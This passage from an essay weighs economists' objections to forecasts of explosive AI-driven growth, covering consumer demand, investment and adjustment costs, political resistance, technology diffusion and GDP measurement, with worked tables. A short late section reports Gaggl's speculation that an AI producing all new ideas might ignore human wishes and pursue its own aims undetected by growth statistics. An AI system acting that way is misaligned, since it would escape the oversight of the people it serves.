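Davidson asked Vollrath what would happen if AI did much of the work of producing goods as well as the research. People could then work less without reducing the inputs to production. Vollrath accepted this in principle but doubted that it would happen in the next 50 to 100 years. Davidson explained that he had in mind robots replacing human workers, so that

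output = A × K,

where A is the level of technology and K is the stock of machines, including robots. Vollrath thought this equation was "probably eventually right".

Human hours do not appear in the equation, so everyone could retire at 35 without reducing output. The argument about leisure therefore applies only while production still needs people, and Davidson's forecast of explosive growth is mostly about the period after that.

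Vollrath then moved the argument from labour to capital. If technology improved enough, he wrote, people might choose to own fewer machines: "How many robot servants can one family use?" To cancel productivity growth of 30%, the stock of machines would again have to shrink by about 23% a year. That would be easier than scrapping buildings at the same rate, because if robots lasted four or five years, their owners would only have to stop replacing them.

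Machines might well be able to multiply much faster than 30% a year. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) used data on American industry to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. This is an estimate of what such an economy could produce. Vollrath accepted that people might be able to have 30% growth without working, but questioned whether they would want it.

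### Things people do not want improved

People tend to spend more on whatever improves slowly, which can hold back growth even if they would like every product to improve. Vollrath added that they may prefer some products as they are. For example, he did not want dinner at a nice restaurant with his wife to be faster or more efficient. He expected that as machines made other things cheap, more people would provide goods and services by traditional methods and advertise the inefficiency as the attraction. He called this "pure speculation", though he already saw hints of it.

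Some customers want a person to do the work, and better technology can't remove that obstacle. A robot might give an excellent massage and still disappoint a customer who wanted a human masseur. But the preference may apply to only part of the product. A diner who wants a slow meal with a human waiter may not care whether robots grew the vegetables, delivered them and washed the dishes, and AI could make all of that cheaper without changing the diner's experience.

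In his report, Davidson had considered a similar case, in which people insist on human carers, priests or athletes. He argued that a single group without this preference could grow explosively and eventually raise world growth. If a group with 1% of world output grew by 40% a year while everyone else grew by 3%, world growth would pass 30% after about 18 years. The group would need to find enough land, energy and materials, and to keep wanting more output throughout.

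### Living like the rich

Davidson also pointed out that most people are far from having everything they want. Average income worldwide is about a sixth of the American average, so raising everyone to the American level would multiply GWP by about six. Some people already have incomes 10 to 1,000 times the American average. Raising everyone to those levels would multiply GWP by about 60 to 6,000.

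Vollrath accepted the first part of this reply. Billions of people lack refrigerators and other durable goods that Americans take for granted, so demand might not slow growth much while they acquired them. He added that at 30% growth, everyone would soon be rich enough for his objection to apply. At that rate, output would rise sixfold in about seven years. That would meet Davidson's definition of explosive growth, provided AI could remove whatever has kept poor countries from catching up.

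Vollrath rejected the comparison with the very rich. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, had roughly 60,000 times Vollrath's wealth, but not 60,000 times as many refrigerators. Vollrath thought Bezos invested most of his income and spent much of the rest on things that take a lot of labour to make. His example was a suit made from yarn that Peruvian villagers spun by hand. If everyone became rich and bought such suits, productivity would grow slowly, because mass production would destroy what made the suits desirable.

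Vollrath illustrated this with a world of 99 ordinary people and one Bezos. Each ordinary person consumes one unit of goods, which takes one unit of inputs to make. Bezos consumes 10,000 units of goods, each of which takes two units of inputs. The table shows what happens if everyone comes to live like Bezos.

| | One Bezos | Everyone lives like Bezos |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 10,099 | 1,000,000 |
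| Inputs | 20,099 | 2,000,000 |
| Productivity | just over 0.5 | 0.5 |

In Vollrath's luxury suit example, productivity falls slightly, as he intended to show, but output rises 99-fold. In his young worker's economy, by contrast, productivity grows explosively but output stays the same. Davidson defines explosive growth by output, so the suit example supports him if the additional inputs are available. Vollrath doubted that people would want to devote so many resources to luxury suits.

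The inputs are a more serious problem if they have to be human labour. A rich person today can buy the labour of hundreds of people because most other people are not rich. If everyone were equally rich, the average person could consume no more than one person's working time in handmade goods and personal services. The habits of today's rich are therefore good evidence for Davidson only where machines could supply what they buy, which might be true of large houses but not of hand-spun suits.

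Vollrath noted that Bezos's investments do not count towards GDP. That is true of buying shares, but GDP does include the new warehouses and equipment that companies build with investors' money. In an economy run by machines, growth depends on how much of the machines' output their owners reinvest. If Bezos is typical, people who already have enough refrigerators go on accumulating wealth. To keep investing, they would need to expect someone to want the eventual products, but they would not have to want those products themselves.

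Vollrath conceded that productivity could rise a hundredfold or a thousandfold before reaching a limit. At 30% growth a year, that would take about 18 or 26 years, respectively. His objection does not show that growth would stay below 30% before reaching such a limit, although he expected the drag on growth to increase as people became richer.

### Wants that do not run out

Vollrath agreed that his argument fails for some kinds of spending. Davidson gave military power as an example. A family has little use for a tenth refrigerator, but rival countries each want more military power than the others. If AI made weapons much cheaper, each side might spend more on them. A growing share of the economy would then go to a product that improves quickly, and overall growth would rise towards that product's growth rate.

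In his report, Davidson used the same reasoning against the idea that spending on human services would eventually crowd out everything else. For that to happen, spending on military technology and control of resources would have to fall towards zero as a share of output. He doubted that everyone would give up power in this way. Forethought's *how fast is post agi growth*, an interview with Binder, is partly about why competition makes it hard for societies to hold themselves to low growth. The argument from rivalry is partly persuasive, but countries can also agree to limit weapons, and an arms race could destroy much of the economy it was expanding.

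People's desire for better health may also have no limit. Davidson asked Vollrath to imagine robots that could mine raw materials and build factories to make more robots, so that their number could grow exponentially without human work until resources ran short. Davidson assumed that robots would be useless for some services, such as haircuts, massages and the work of priests, and that for others, such as a butler's, additional robots would just get in the way.

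He thought people might build enough robots for their immediate needs and then stop, or they might keep building them to do research, especially into human health, for which they would pay a great deal. He asked whether limited demand would prevent the second outcome.

Vollrath replied that it might not. He thought people would probably always want better health, even if the improvements were tiny, and might want it more as they became richer, since a comfortable life is worth prolonging. By contrast, he said he would not always want more butlers. If the robots were finding ways to help people live longer, he could see people continuing to produce them, or letting them produce themselves "ad infinitum".

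This is a large concession, because it means the number of robots could grow explosively even if most ordinary wants were satisfied. New robots would count as investment, so they would add to GWP before their research produced any cures. But slow medical trials could delay the cures, and people might stop paying for more robots if the results were disappointing.

The exchange did not change Vollrath's overall view. Two years later, in an *Economic Growth Blog* post titled "Will AI cause explosive economic growth?", Vollrath (2023) answered "No" in the subtitle. The objection still has supporters. Understanding AI's *How consumer demand could limit AI-driven growth* also expresses doubt about forecasts of 30% growth.

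### Gaggl's limit on consumption

Gaggl tried to work out how long explosive growth could last before people had all they could use. He assumed that AI did all the work, that people stayed in charge and owned everything it produced, and that they shared the output equally. Under these assumptions, the only reason for further growth was to let people consume more. He thought there must be a maximum to how much they could consume, since people have limited time and the Earth has limited space.

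For a rough upper limit, he used the increase in Bill Gates's net worth between 2017 and 2018, about $4 billion. He put average income worldwide at about $23,000 a year. The average person would take about 46 years to reach $4 billion a year at 30% growth, and more than 600 years at 2%. The table compares this with Davidson's targets, assuming a constant population.

| Average income worldwide reaches | Multiple of the starting level | Years at 30% growth | Years at 2% growth |
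|---|---|---|---|
| The American average | 6 | 7 | 90 |
| 10 times the American average | 60 | 16 | 207 |
| 1,000 times the American average | 6,000 | 33 | 439 |
| $4 billion | 174,000 | 46 | 609 |

Population growth makes little difference to how long it would take to reach $4 billion per person. Gaggl found that at 30% growth, it would take less than 50 years if the population doubled to 15 billion, and about 56 years with 100 billion people.

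The choice of limit matters more, and $4 billion is probably much too high. That is how much richer Gates became in a year, and Vollrath's point about Bezos was that very rich people do not spend most of what they gain. But even a limit of $1 million a year would allow about 14 years of 30% annual growth. If the new income were shared unequally, growth could slow sooner, because the people receiving most of it might run out of uses for it while others were still poor.

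Gaggl's calculation suggested to him that a few decades of explosive growth were conceivable, because people could become enormously richer before reaching any plausible limit. But he doubted forecasts in which growth keeps accelerating far into the future. He asked what the point of more AI research would be once everyone had as much as they could consume.

Davidson answered that research could go on improving what people consume without using more resources, so growth might last longer than Gaggl's figures suggested. Gaggl agreed that it might continue for many reasons, but said that people who already had enough might want more variety instead of more output. Innovation and happiness could then keep increasing while GWP per person stopped growing. He noted that at 2% growth nobody would need to worry about this for another 600 to 800 years, but at 30% it could matter quite soon.

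## Adjustment costs, political resistance and weak institutions

Jones doubted that factories, vehicles and power stations could be built quickly enough to supply 30% more of everything each year, even if people wanted it. Replacing equipment takes time, the people who lose from the change would resist it, and many countries still do not make full use of existing technology.

### Replacing a country's equipment

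Jones noted that at 30% growth, income per person would double about every two and a half years and be roughly a thousand times higher after 25 years. A gain that large would almost certainly require new kinds of equipment. When travel moved from horses to airplanes, airports, supply chains and trained crews replaced stables and coach drivers. Jones imagined that the next step might be an underground railway that crosses the United States in a minute. Even if engineers could design one, people would still have to dig the tunnels and scrap the airplanes.

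Jones did not estimate the cost, but simple arithmetic shows how large it could be. Suppose an economy's capital is worth three times its yearly output, and 5% of the capital wears out each year. (American capital was worth about 3.5 times output in 2019, on figures that Erdil and Besiroglu used.) To grow by 3% a year at that ratio, the economy has to invest 24% of its output, 9% to expand its capital and 15% to replace what wears out. To grow by 30% a year, it would have to invest 105% of its output, 90% to expand and 15% to replace. New inventions would raise this figure by making old equipment obsolete. If owners scrapped 20% of their capital each year instead of 5%, it would be 150%.

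Growth of 30% therefore requires a given amount of capital to produce much more than it does now. In Davidson's fully automated economy, if people invested 25% of output and 5% of capital wore out each year, capital would have to produce 1.4 times its own value a year, compared with a third of its value in the example above.

Cheap AI workers could make up much of this difference by getting more out of each factory and machine. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that an AI system able to do one person's work might cost about $15,000. In their model, the AI workers and their equipment would together produce about 1.5 times their own value each year, enough for 30% growth if people invested only a fifth of output. But the same figures imply that each AI worker would have only about $6,400 worth of other equipment, compared with about $390,000 for each American worker in 2019.

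The model allows such a large reduction because it assumes that extra workers can easily make up for missing equipment, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. The estimates from past machinery are mostly between 0.3 and 0.7. The next table extends the same example to lower elasticities, assuming that AI workers are free and unlimited, equipment does not improve, and 30% of income originally goes to capital.

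| Elasticity between workers and equipment | Most that AI workers can multiply output from existing equipment | Share of output needed as investment for 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 11 times | 9% |
| 0.5 | 3.3 times | 32% |
| 0.3 | 1.7 times | 63% |

Erdil and Besiroglu note that some East Asian countries have saved 40% of their output, so 32% is achievable. An investment rate of 63% would leave little for people to live on. At an elasticity of 0.3, growth would also need better equipment, which would bring back Jones's problem of replacing the old equipment.

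Construction delays would also slow growth, because money invested today turns into working equipment only gradually. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula for this effect implies that an average delay of three years would cut 30% growth to about 19%, and a ten-year delay would cut it to about 13%. They considered the effect small compared with the other uncertainties in their model, but it is large enough to take an economy below Davidson's 30% threshold. With a three-year delay, an economy would reach 30% growth only if it could grow by 57% a year without the delay. Delays would lower growth for as long as they persisted, so they could prevent explosive growth as well as postpone it.

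The fastest growth on record gives some idea of how quickly a country can build. Davidson put China's peak rate of catch-up growth at 8% a year, while Erdil and Besiroglu cited sustained rates of about 10% and a one-time rate of about 15%. They thought AI could plausibly help an economy double the 15% rate. However, China could buy or copy equipment that other countries had already developed, an advantage the leading economies would lack.

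Davidson's answer is that AI could supply expert services without much new infrastructure, which would avoid some of this construction. If the rest of the economy kept growing by 3% a year, the new services would have to make up about a fifth of total output after one year of 30% growth, and nearly 70% after five. A fifth would be enough to meet Davidson's definition, but 70% is much harder to reach, because of the Baumol effect and because running that much AI would itself require data centres and power stations.

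Jones accepted that 30% growth was more plausible for a limited period, such as a decade, than indefinitely. He calculated that a century of growth at that rate would make people 250 billion times richer. Davidson agreed that such growth becomes less plausible the longer it has to last.

### Who would resist

Airlines and pilots would have good reason to oppose an invention that made their airplanes and skills worthless. Jones pointed out that even at ordinary growth rates, displaced workers and business owners ask governments for protection. He expected doctors and lawyers to try to stop AI from taking their work. He also doubted that governments would quickly dismiss nearly all their employees, many of whom belong to powerful unions.

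Davidson agreed that in many places the law would stop AI from openly replacing professionals. He suggested that AI could still do most of the work, with a qualified person giving legal approval. An Illinois law of August 2025 takes roughly this approach to psychotherapy. It bars AI from counselling patients, but a licensed therapist may use it to draft a treatment plan, which the therapist then reviews and approves.

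How much this arrangement would help depends on how long the approval takes. If a doctor spends 30 minutes on each patient and AI reduces that to five minutes of checking, the doctor can treat six times as many patients. Output growing at 30% a year would reach that level in about seven years, after which the time spent checking would limit it. Jones made this point in his reply to Davidson, arguing that AI will have only a limited effect if professionals are still needed for part of the job. Doctors could approve the AI's work without reading it, but they would risk being held responsible for its mistakes.

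In *The Great Inflection?* (2023), Clancy and Besiroglu debated how much such rules would matter. Matt Clancy, an economist at Open Philanthropy, listed many that already exist in the United States. Carmakers usually have to sell through dealers, builders need planning permission, and drug companies have to run clinical trials. Lawyers, plumbers and cosmetologists need licences. He did not expect any one of these rules to prevent explosive growth, but thought that together they might, along with shortages of materials, data and time. He expected governments to update the rules eventually, but slowly, through democratic politics.

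Clancy also suggested that political resistance could strengthen the Baumol effect. The industries with the best political protection might come to make up a large share of the economy while governments removed obstacles elsewhere. Further progress in AI would then add less to growth. This would keep growth down beyond the original delay, but only if the protection lasted.

Tamay Besiroglu replied that AI could raise output so much that people would have very strong reasons to remove or evade the rules. He added that the cost of training a given AI model was falling by about 60% a year. After ten years at that rate, it would be almost 10,000 times cheaper, and governments would need extensive surveillance to stop people from training one. This is a better argument against limits on developing AI than against limits on using it. Even if anyone can train a medical AI at home, a government can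 regulate how a hospital treats patients, because the hospital has an address, a licence and an insurer.

Besiroglu also thought that AI might weaken workers' political power by making their labour less valuable and by helping governments suppress protests. Clancy objected that this assumes AI has already become as powerful as Besiroglu expects. If other bottlenecks hold AI back, he argued, workers will keep much of their influence and can go on resisting. Assuming AI becomes able to do most or all human tasks, Clancy put the chance of at least a decade of growth at ten times the past rate at 10–20%, and Besiroglu put it at 65%.

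### Countries that are already behind

Davidson argued in part that AI could multiply world output by raising everyone to the living standards of today's rich. Jones thought this was a different problem from speeding up progress at the frontier. Most people live in countries where consumption is 5 to 20 times lower than in the leading economies, and in some it is 100 times lower. The technology that would make these countries richer already exists. Economists usually explain why they haven't adopted it by pointing to insecure property rights, unreliable contracts, corruption, political instability and civil conflict. Jones had seen no argument that AI would solve these problems.

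Davidson replied that poor countries also lack skilled labour, which AI could supply directly. He believed that countries' scores on cognitive tests explained much of the difference in their incomes. He pointed out that skilled people who move from rich countries to poor ones usually still earn high salaries, though somewhat lower than at home. If skill is valuable in poor countries, a large supply of it should raise their incomes considerably.

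The evidence from migrants is weaker than it looks because many of them work for foreign companies or aid agencies that bring their own money and equipment. Their pay may reflect what skill is worth in a well-funded organisation rather than in the local economy. Even excellent advice from an AI system would do little for a farmer who avoids digging a well because an official might seize the land. AI could help governments audit spending or keep property records, but officials who profit from corruption might refuse to use it.

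Access to AI itself may be a smaller obstacle. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues studied more than 30 million code changes by about 160,000 developers. They estimated that AI was writing 29% of the Python functions (small units of a program) that US developers produced, and that the US lead over other countries was shrinking. Software spreads easily across borders, but programmers already have computers and internet connections and can do much of their work without relying on local roads or courts.

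Weak institutions could keep billions of people poor without preventing explosive growth as Davidson defined it. If countries with half of world output grew by 40% a year while the rest grew by 3%, world growth would start at 21.5% and pass his 30% threshold in a little over three years. Jones's argument is therefore mainly an objection to forecasts that depend on poor countries catching up.

### One region that allows it

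Davidson accepted that political resistance could significantly delay explosive growth, but he did not think resistance could prevent it permanently. He argued that if a single region let AI and robots automate its economy, that region would eventually produce most of the world's output unless others copied it, which he thought they probably would. He made much the same argument about groups that do not insist on human workers.

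The size of the region matters a great deal. The next table extends the earlier example of a group with 1% of world output to larger regions. Growth is again 40% a year inside the region and 3% elsewhere.

| Region's initial share of world output | Years until world growth reaches 30% | Growth in the region's own output by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18 | more than 400 times |
| 10% | 10 | 33 times |
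| 25% | 7 | 10 times |

A small region might run out of space. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that people have built on about 1.5% of the world's habitable land. If a region had built on the same share and used land no more efficiently as it grew, it could expand about 67-fold, which is enough for the two larger regions in the table but not for the smallest. Energy is less restrictive in principle, since they estimate that sunlight could support about a thousand times the world's present energy use, but the region would still have to build power stations fast enough.

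A fast-growing region would also need to trade with slower-growing ones. If it started out using 5% of the world's copper and needed 40% more each year, it would need all of today's supply within nine years. Mines elsewhere would have to expand much faster than the economies around them, or copper would become expensive. To pay for its imports, the region would have to sell more and more to slow-growing customers, which would push down its export prices. Its share of world output would then rise more slowly than the quantity of goods it made.

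Other governments can interfere by restricting access to chips, as the United States did in October 2022 when it restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. A small region that could not make its own chips would depend on foreign suppliers, whose governments might not share its support for automation. Such restrictions would be less effective against a large economy that could eventually build its own chip industry.

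Rival countries would also worry about a neighbour whose economy, and perhaps its armed forces, doubled every two years. They might attack it, cut off its trade or, as Davidson expected, automate their own economies. Erdil and Besiroglu think that military competition would make controls on AI work more like nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without stopping it. They think regulation is unlikely (10–33%) to block explosive growth.

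They also cite Britain's attempt to keep its industrial technology to itself. From the 1780s, the government banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery. Smugglers took workers, machines and blueprints out of the country anyway, and the government repealed the bans in the 1840s. This supports Davidson's claim that valuable technology spreads despite official efforts to contain it. It is weaker evidence about resistance from workers at home, because foreign buyers wanted the machines.

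### How quickly technology spreads

Most technologies have spread slowly even without bans. In 2010, the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. Newer technologies spread faster. If AI able to replace workers arrived in 2040 and took 45 years to spread, it would still be in general use before 2100.

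Slow adoption can lower peak growth as well as delay it. If AI eventually multiplied output by 100, spreading that gain evenly over 45 years would mean growth of about 11% a year. Growth would reach 30% only if the gain came within about 17 years. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the gain would be uneven because automating the last few tasks adds the most to output, so a steady pace of automation produces slow growth at first and very fast growth near the end. Their argument depends on AI eventually taking over nearly every task, including those that law or custom protects.

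Surveys of American firms show AI spreading faster than most earlier technologies, though from a low base. In November 2025, the Census Bureau switched from asking firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services to asking whether they used it in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026), so the earlier figures are not comparable. On the new question, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) puts use at 18% of firms between November 2025 and January 2026. The office-space company WeWork analyzed the same survey and found that use rose from 17.7% in January to 21.7% in July 2026, according to Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *TIME’s 2026 Best Colleges Ranking*. If use kept rising by four percentage points every six months, half of American firms would be using AI by early 2030.

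The share of firms that use AI understates the share of people who work with it, because large firms adopt it sooner. The Census Bureau reports in *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) that 37% of firms with at least 250 employees use AI. Weighting firms by employment raises the overall figure for the winter from 18% to 32%. Workers also use AI without their employers reporting it. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) cites a survey in which about 41% of individuals said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work.

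These figures don't measure how much work AI has taken over. A firm counts as a user if it uses AI in even one business function, and 57% of the firms that use AI have it in three functions or fewer, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. The surveys are good evidence that firms will try AI quickly, but they give little reason to expect firms to reorganise around it soon.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied how AI tools affected the work of more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Using records of the developers' work and AI use, it compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. Tools that complete lines of code raised coding activity by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with agents that work on their own.

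Developers with AI tools started 50% more projects but issued only 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the parts of the process that still depend on people. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, below even the low estimates for past machinery. They also found a moderate increase in the number of new apps on four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

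The gap between code and releases may be temporary, since AI could later take over testing, reviewing and publishing too. It could last if firms or regulators insist that people keep doing those jobs. Automation might not fix the separate problem of the lack of extra use, because customers have limited time to use apps even if developers produce many more of them.

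## Whether world product would record an economy run by AI

Korinek began his review by asking "growth in what?" Gross world product (GWP) is the value of final goods and services, and economists defined "final" from the point of view of people, so AI systems could produce and use far more each year while GWP barely grew. This objection concerns output that GWP does not count, whereas Vollrath had distinguished productivity from output.

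### What counts as final

As Korinek explained, final goods are either things people consume, such as food, or capital goods that last for several years and help to produce things for people. Statisticians leave intermediate goods, which businesses use up in production, out of world product because the price of the final product already includes them. If they counted both bread and the flour used to make it, they would count the flour twice.

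Suppose a company builds a server farm for $10 billion, all of which counts as investment. Each year the farm uses $1 billion of electricity and maintenance, and the company sells $3 billion of AI services. If households buy the services, they add $3 billion to final consumption, and the electricity and maintenance add nothing more because they are intermediate inputs. If an advertising agency buys the services, they are intermediate inputs too, and their value appears only in the prices of the products people eventually buy.

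Korinek thought a growing AI economy might shrink measured human output, which could happen if AI systems outbid households for energy. Electricity that heats a home counts as final consumption, but it adds nothing to GDP if it instead runs an AI system whose work nobody buys. If energy makes up 6% of household consumption and AI systems take a third of it, real consumption falls by 2%. GDP falls with it unless the AI systems produce something that counts as a final good or service.

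Investment makes his scenario harder to defend. He described capital goods as ultimately serving human consumption, but statisticians count new equipment regardless of who benefits. An AI economy that grew by building more server farms, power stations and robots would add all of them to GWP. In Davidson's fully automated economy, new machines are a large part of output, so its growth would show up clearly in GWP. GWP could stay flat only if AI systems advanced mainly through better software, or if chip prices fell so fast that total spending on chips stayed small.

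### The two islands

Korinek imagined two islands that trade with each other. People live on one, where technology hardly changes, and sell simple goods such as oil. AI systems occupy the other, where technology doubles every year, and sell people impressive services. These services are a small part of what people buy, so human income rises only modestly, and higher energy prices offset some of the gain. Meanwhile, GDP on the AI island almost doubles every year, and Korinek wrote that this could continue indefinitely.

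He gave no further numbers, but suppose people spend 2% of their income on AI services, 6% on energy and 92% on everything else. Each year, AI services halve in price relative to incomes and everything else becomes 0.5% cheaper. The table shows what happens to people who own no energy supplies, if their spending shares stay the same.

| Yearly rise in the price of energy | Yearly growth of real income |
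|---|---|
| None | 1.9% |
| 10% | 1.3% |
| 40% | −0.2% |

With energy prices rising by 10% a year, these people are 14% richer after ten years. If the AI island grows by 95% a year, its output is about 800 times larger by then.

The fall in the last row depends on who owns the energy. People on Korinek's island sell oil, so a higher price makes the owners of oil wells richer but hurts everyone else. People as a group would lose only if they no longer owned most of the scarce resources. *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, from the Darden School of Business, describes a harsher scenario from Korinek's earlier work, in which superintelligent machines or enhanced humans take a growing share of scarce resources and push ordinary people below subsistence.

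Energy may not stay scarce, however. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) put natural resources' share of income below 5% and saw no appreciable rise in it. They thought a hard limit on resources was unlikely to matter in the foreseeable future, partly because sunlight supplies far more energy than people use. Energy prices could still rise for years if AI companies' demand for electricity grew faster than anyone could build power stations.

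The same survey finds that fully automating production would raise the long-run growth rate more than tenfold, even if the supply of land is fixed and 5% of income goes to landowners. This is consistent with the story of the islands, because output in these models includes machines used to build more machines. People's consumption could grow much more slowly.

### Upheaval without explosive growth

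Korinek called an AI take-off alongside a relatively stagnant human economy "one of the central scenarios for me personally". He told Davidson that the report had left out the possibility, "or perhaps likelihood", that transformative AI would arrive without a large increase in GWP, or even with a fall in human living standards.

A low probability of 30% GWP growth therefore does not imply a low probability of upheaval. Someone could accept Vollrath's near-zero figure for explosive growth and still expect AI systems to run most industries and use most of the world's electricity. Cotra's definition of transformative AI also excludes Korinek's scenario, because it requires growth of 20–30%. Korinek's objection makes estimates of the probability of explosive growth less useful to anyone who wants to know when AI might become dangerous, though it gives no reason to think such growth is more likely.

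Davidson took up the point when he and Jones discussed how long growth of 30% could last. He distinguished human GDP from an AI GDP that could include what AI systems and robots consume, and he thought AI GDP could plausibly grow at 30% for longer. He credited the idea to Korinek. Gaggl's argument that people may run out of time to consume things would not apply to machines.

Another difficulty with counting AI consumption is how to value it. Suppose the AI island starts with 1% of combined output and grows by 95% a year, while the human island grows by 1.3%. At constant prices, combined growth passes 30% after about six years. But if the price of AI output falls as fast as its quantity rises, the AI share stays at 1% and combined growth stays near 2%. Economists would have to decide what one AI system's work is worth to another. Using Davidson's broader measure would also change the question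 from the one in his report, since people might gain little from the growth it recorded.

Gaggl had assumed that people would stay in control of AI, but he asked what reason there was to believe it. An AI that produced all the new ideas might decide to ignore what people want. He also asked how anyone could know that it would then look for ideas that raised growth, rather than pursue other aims. Measured investment could soar if those aims required ever more power stations and factories, but GWP might stagnate or fall if they required little equipment. Growth figures would therefore be a poor way to detect a loss of control.

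### What a billionaire's basket is worth

Even the human part of GWP becomes hard to measure when prices and products change quickly. Davidson met this problem when Vollrath objected to his comparison with the very rich. Suppose Jeff Bezos's consumption costs 10,000 times as much as the average American's. Davidson asked whether average consumption would really rise 10,000-fold if everyone consumed the same things, since their price would fall. Vollrath's reply was mainly about the labour and capital needed to make such luxuries, but the price problem also applies to ordinary goods.

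Suppose a person buys 90 meals at $10 each and one hour of expert advice for $100. Over ten years, AI reduces the price of advice to 10 cents an hour. The person now buys 1,000 hours of advice and the same 90 meals, and still spends $1,000. Real consumption has risen, but how much it has risen depends on the prices used to value the meals and advice.

| How to value the two baskets | Growth over ten years | Growth per year |
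|---|---|---|
| At the old prices | 101 times | 59% |
| At the new prices | 11% more | 1% |
| Year by year, at the spending shares of the time | 2 times | 7% |

The 1,000 hours of advice are worth $100,000 at the old prices and $100 at the new ones. The last row links many small changes, giving advice a weight of 10% in each because that is its share of spending throughout. American statisticians use a linked index of this general kind. All three figures describe the same purchases, but only the first would count as explosive growth if it applied to the whole world. Davidson's 10,000-fold increase uses today's prices, so it is a figure of the first type.

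Linked indexes have their own problem, which *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) illustrates with an economy that produces only food and grows by 5% a year. Someone then invents the string quartet, and the supply of performances grows by 1% a year. People shift their spending towards quartets, as they did towards the slower-growing product in Vollrath's example, and measured growth falls from 5% towards 1%. They have as much food as they would have had without quartets, and the music as well, so they are better off, but their real GDP is lower. If the quartets later disappear, GDP falls further, even though people have the same food they would have had if quartets had never been invented.

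The difficulty arises because people's tastes differ and because they spend their money in different proportions as they become richer. Trammell shows that the index would be reliable if neither were true. If AI kept inventing desirable products that initially improved slowly, prosperity could grow explosively while measured growth stayed low. Better surveys of what people would pay for free software would correct some errors in GDP, but not this one.

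Trammell expects full automation, but in his personal judgement the chance of explosive GDP growth is about one half. He gave about a one in three chance that some good in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or human company, would permanently hold growth to no more than about ten times its present rate, even if AI had automated everything else. That limit is roughly Davidson's threshold for explosive growth. Allowing for other ways in which growth might stay low, Trammell put the overall chance of staying within the limit at one half. In the other half of cases, growth could go far beyond it, because machines might copy themselves extremely fast.

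### AI in today's national accounts

Korinek has since made estimates based on his islands. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) treated American data centres and AI laboratories as a separate country that imports electricity and human labour. They estimated how much computing the data centres did from their electricity use, then valued it at the chips' rental prices. The table compares their accounts with the usual ones.

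| Item | Contribution to "AI GDP" in 2025 | Treatment in ordinary national accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for training and research | +$110 billion | Research and development, which counts as investment |
| AI services | +$164 billion | Final consumption if households buy them, mostly intermediate if firms do |
| Electricity | −$12 billion | Intermediate good |
| Human labour | −$11 billion | Wages, which are part of GDP |
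| New chips and data centres | Zero, because the AI economy imports them | Investment |
| Total | $251 billion | No separate total |

Spending on data centres is the most visible part of AI in ordinary statistics, but it adds nothing directly to AI GDP. It also adds less to American GDP than the amount spent, because statisticians add imported chips to investment and then subtract them as imports. The chips still count towards the GDP of the country that made them, and therefore towards GWP.

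The official accounts contain no figure to compare with the $251 billion. In *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP*, Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026) explain that the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles American GDP, has no product category solely for AI. Its tables are detailed enough to list three kinds of powered circular saw blade for woodworking, but they combine AI chips, software and research with other products. The bureau could build a "satellite account", a supplementary set of figures like the one that put the digital economy at 10% of GDP, but it would probably need private data, including prices.

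Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) points out that most of the roughly $250 billion spent on AI each year is already in GDP, even if it can't be identified separately. It is harder to determine how much more AI each dollar buys. Korinek and McKelvey tracked the cheapest model at each level of performance and found that the price of a given amount of text fell by about 97% a year. Answers to test questions also became about 2.2 times longer each year, so the price per answer fell by 94%. A dollar therefore bought about 16 times as much AI output as it had a year earlier.

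Spending on AI services rose about 2.4-fold in 2025, while their real output rose about 39-fold. Real AI GDP, which also includes training, rose about 27-fold because training improved more slowly. That is far faster than the doubling in Korinek's original story, yet the American economy as a whole grew moderately. The contrast resembles his two islands on a small scale, since AI GDP was less than 1% of American output.

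The 2,600% figure measures performance on tests, which may not correspond to economic value. A firm that uses a much better model to write the same routine email gains little. Korinek and McKelvey also had to assume that half of all computing went to training and research, and they had little information on AI companies' profit margins. They did not claim that current errors were large enough to matter much for GDP. If all the measured improvement had passed into final products, it would have added at most four percentage points to American growth in 2025.

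That upper limit depends on which year's prices are used. With American output at roughly $30 trillion, valuing AI output at 2024 prices would add about nine percentage points to growth in 2025, while valuing it at 2025 prices would add less than one.

AI cannot remain a small part of GDP if spending on it keeps rising at the recent pace. AI GDP grew by about 145% in 2025, before adjustment for quality. If that continued while total American spending grew by 5% a year, AI GDP would equal about a quarter of American GDP by 2029. Korinek's scenario therefore requires growth in AI spending to slow sharply, perhaps because prices keep collapsing. Korinek and McKelvey suggest that the price decline may slow or reverse once AI competes mainly with human workers rather than with older AI. The growth of the AI economy could then appear in GDP quite suddenly.
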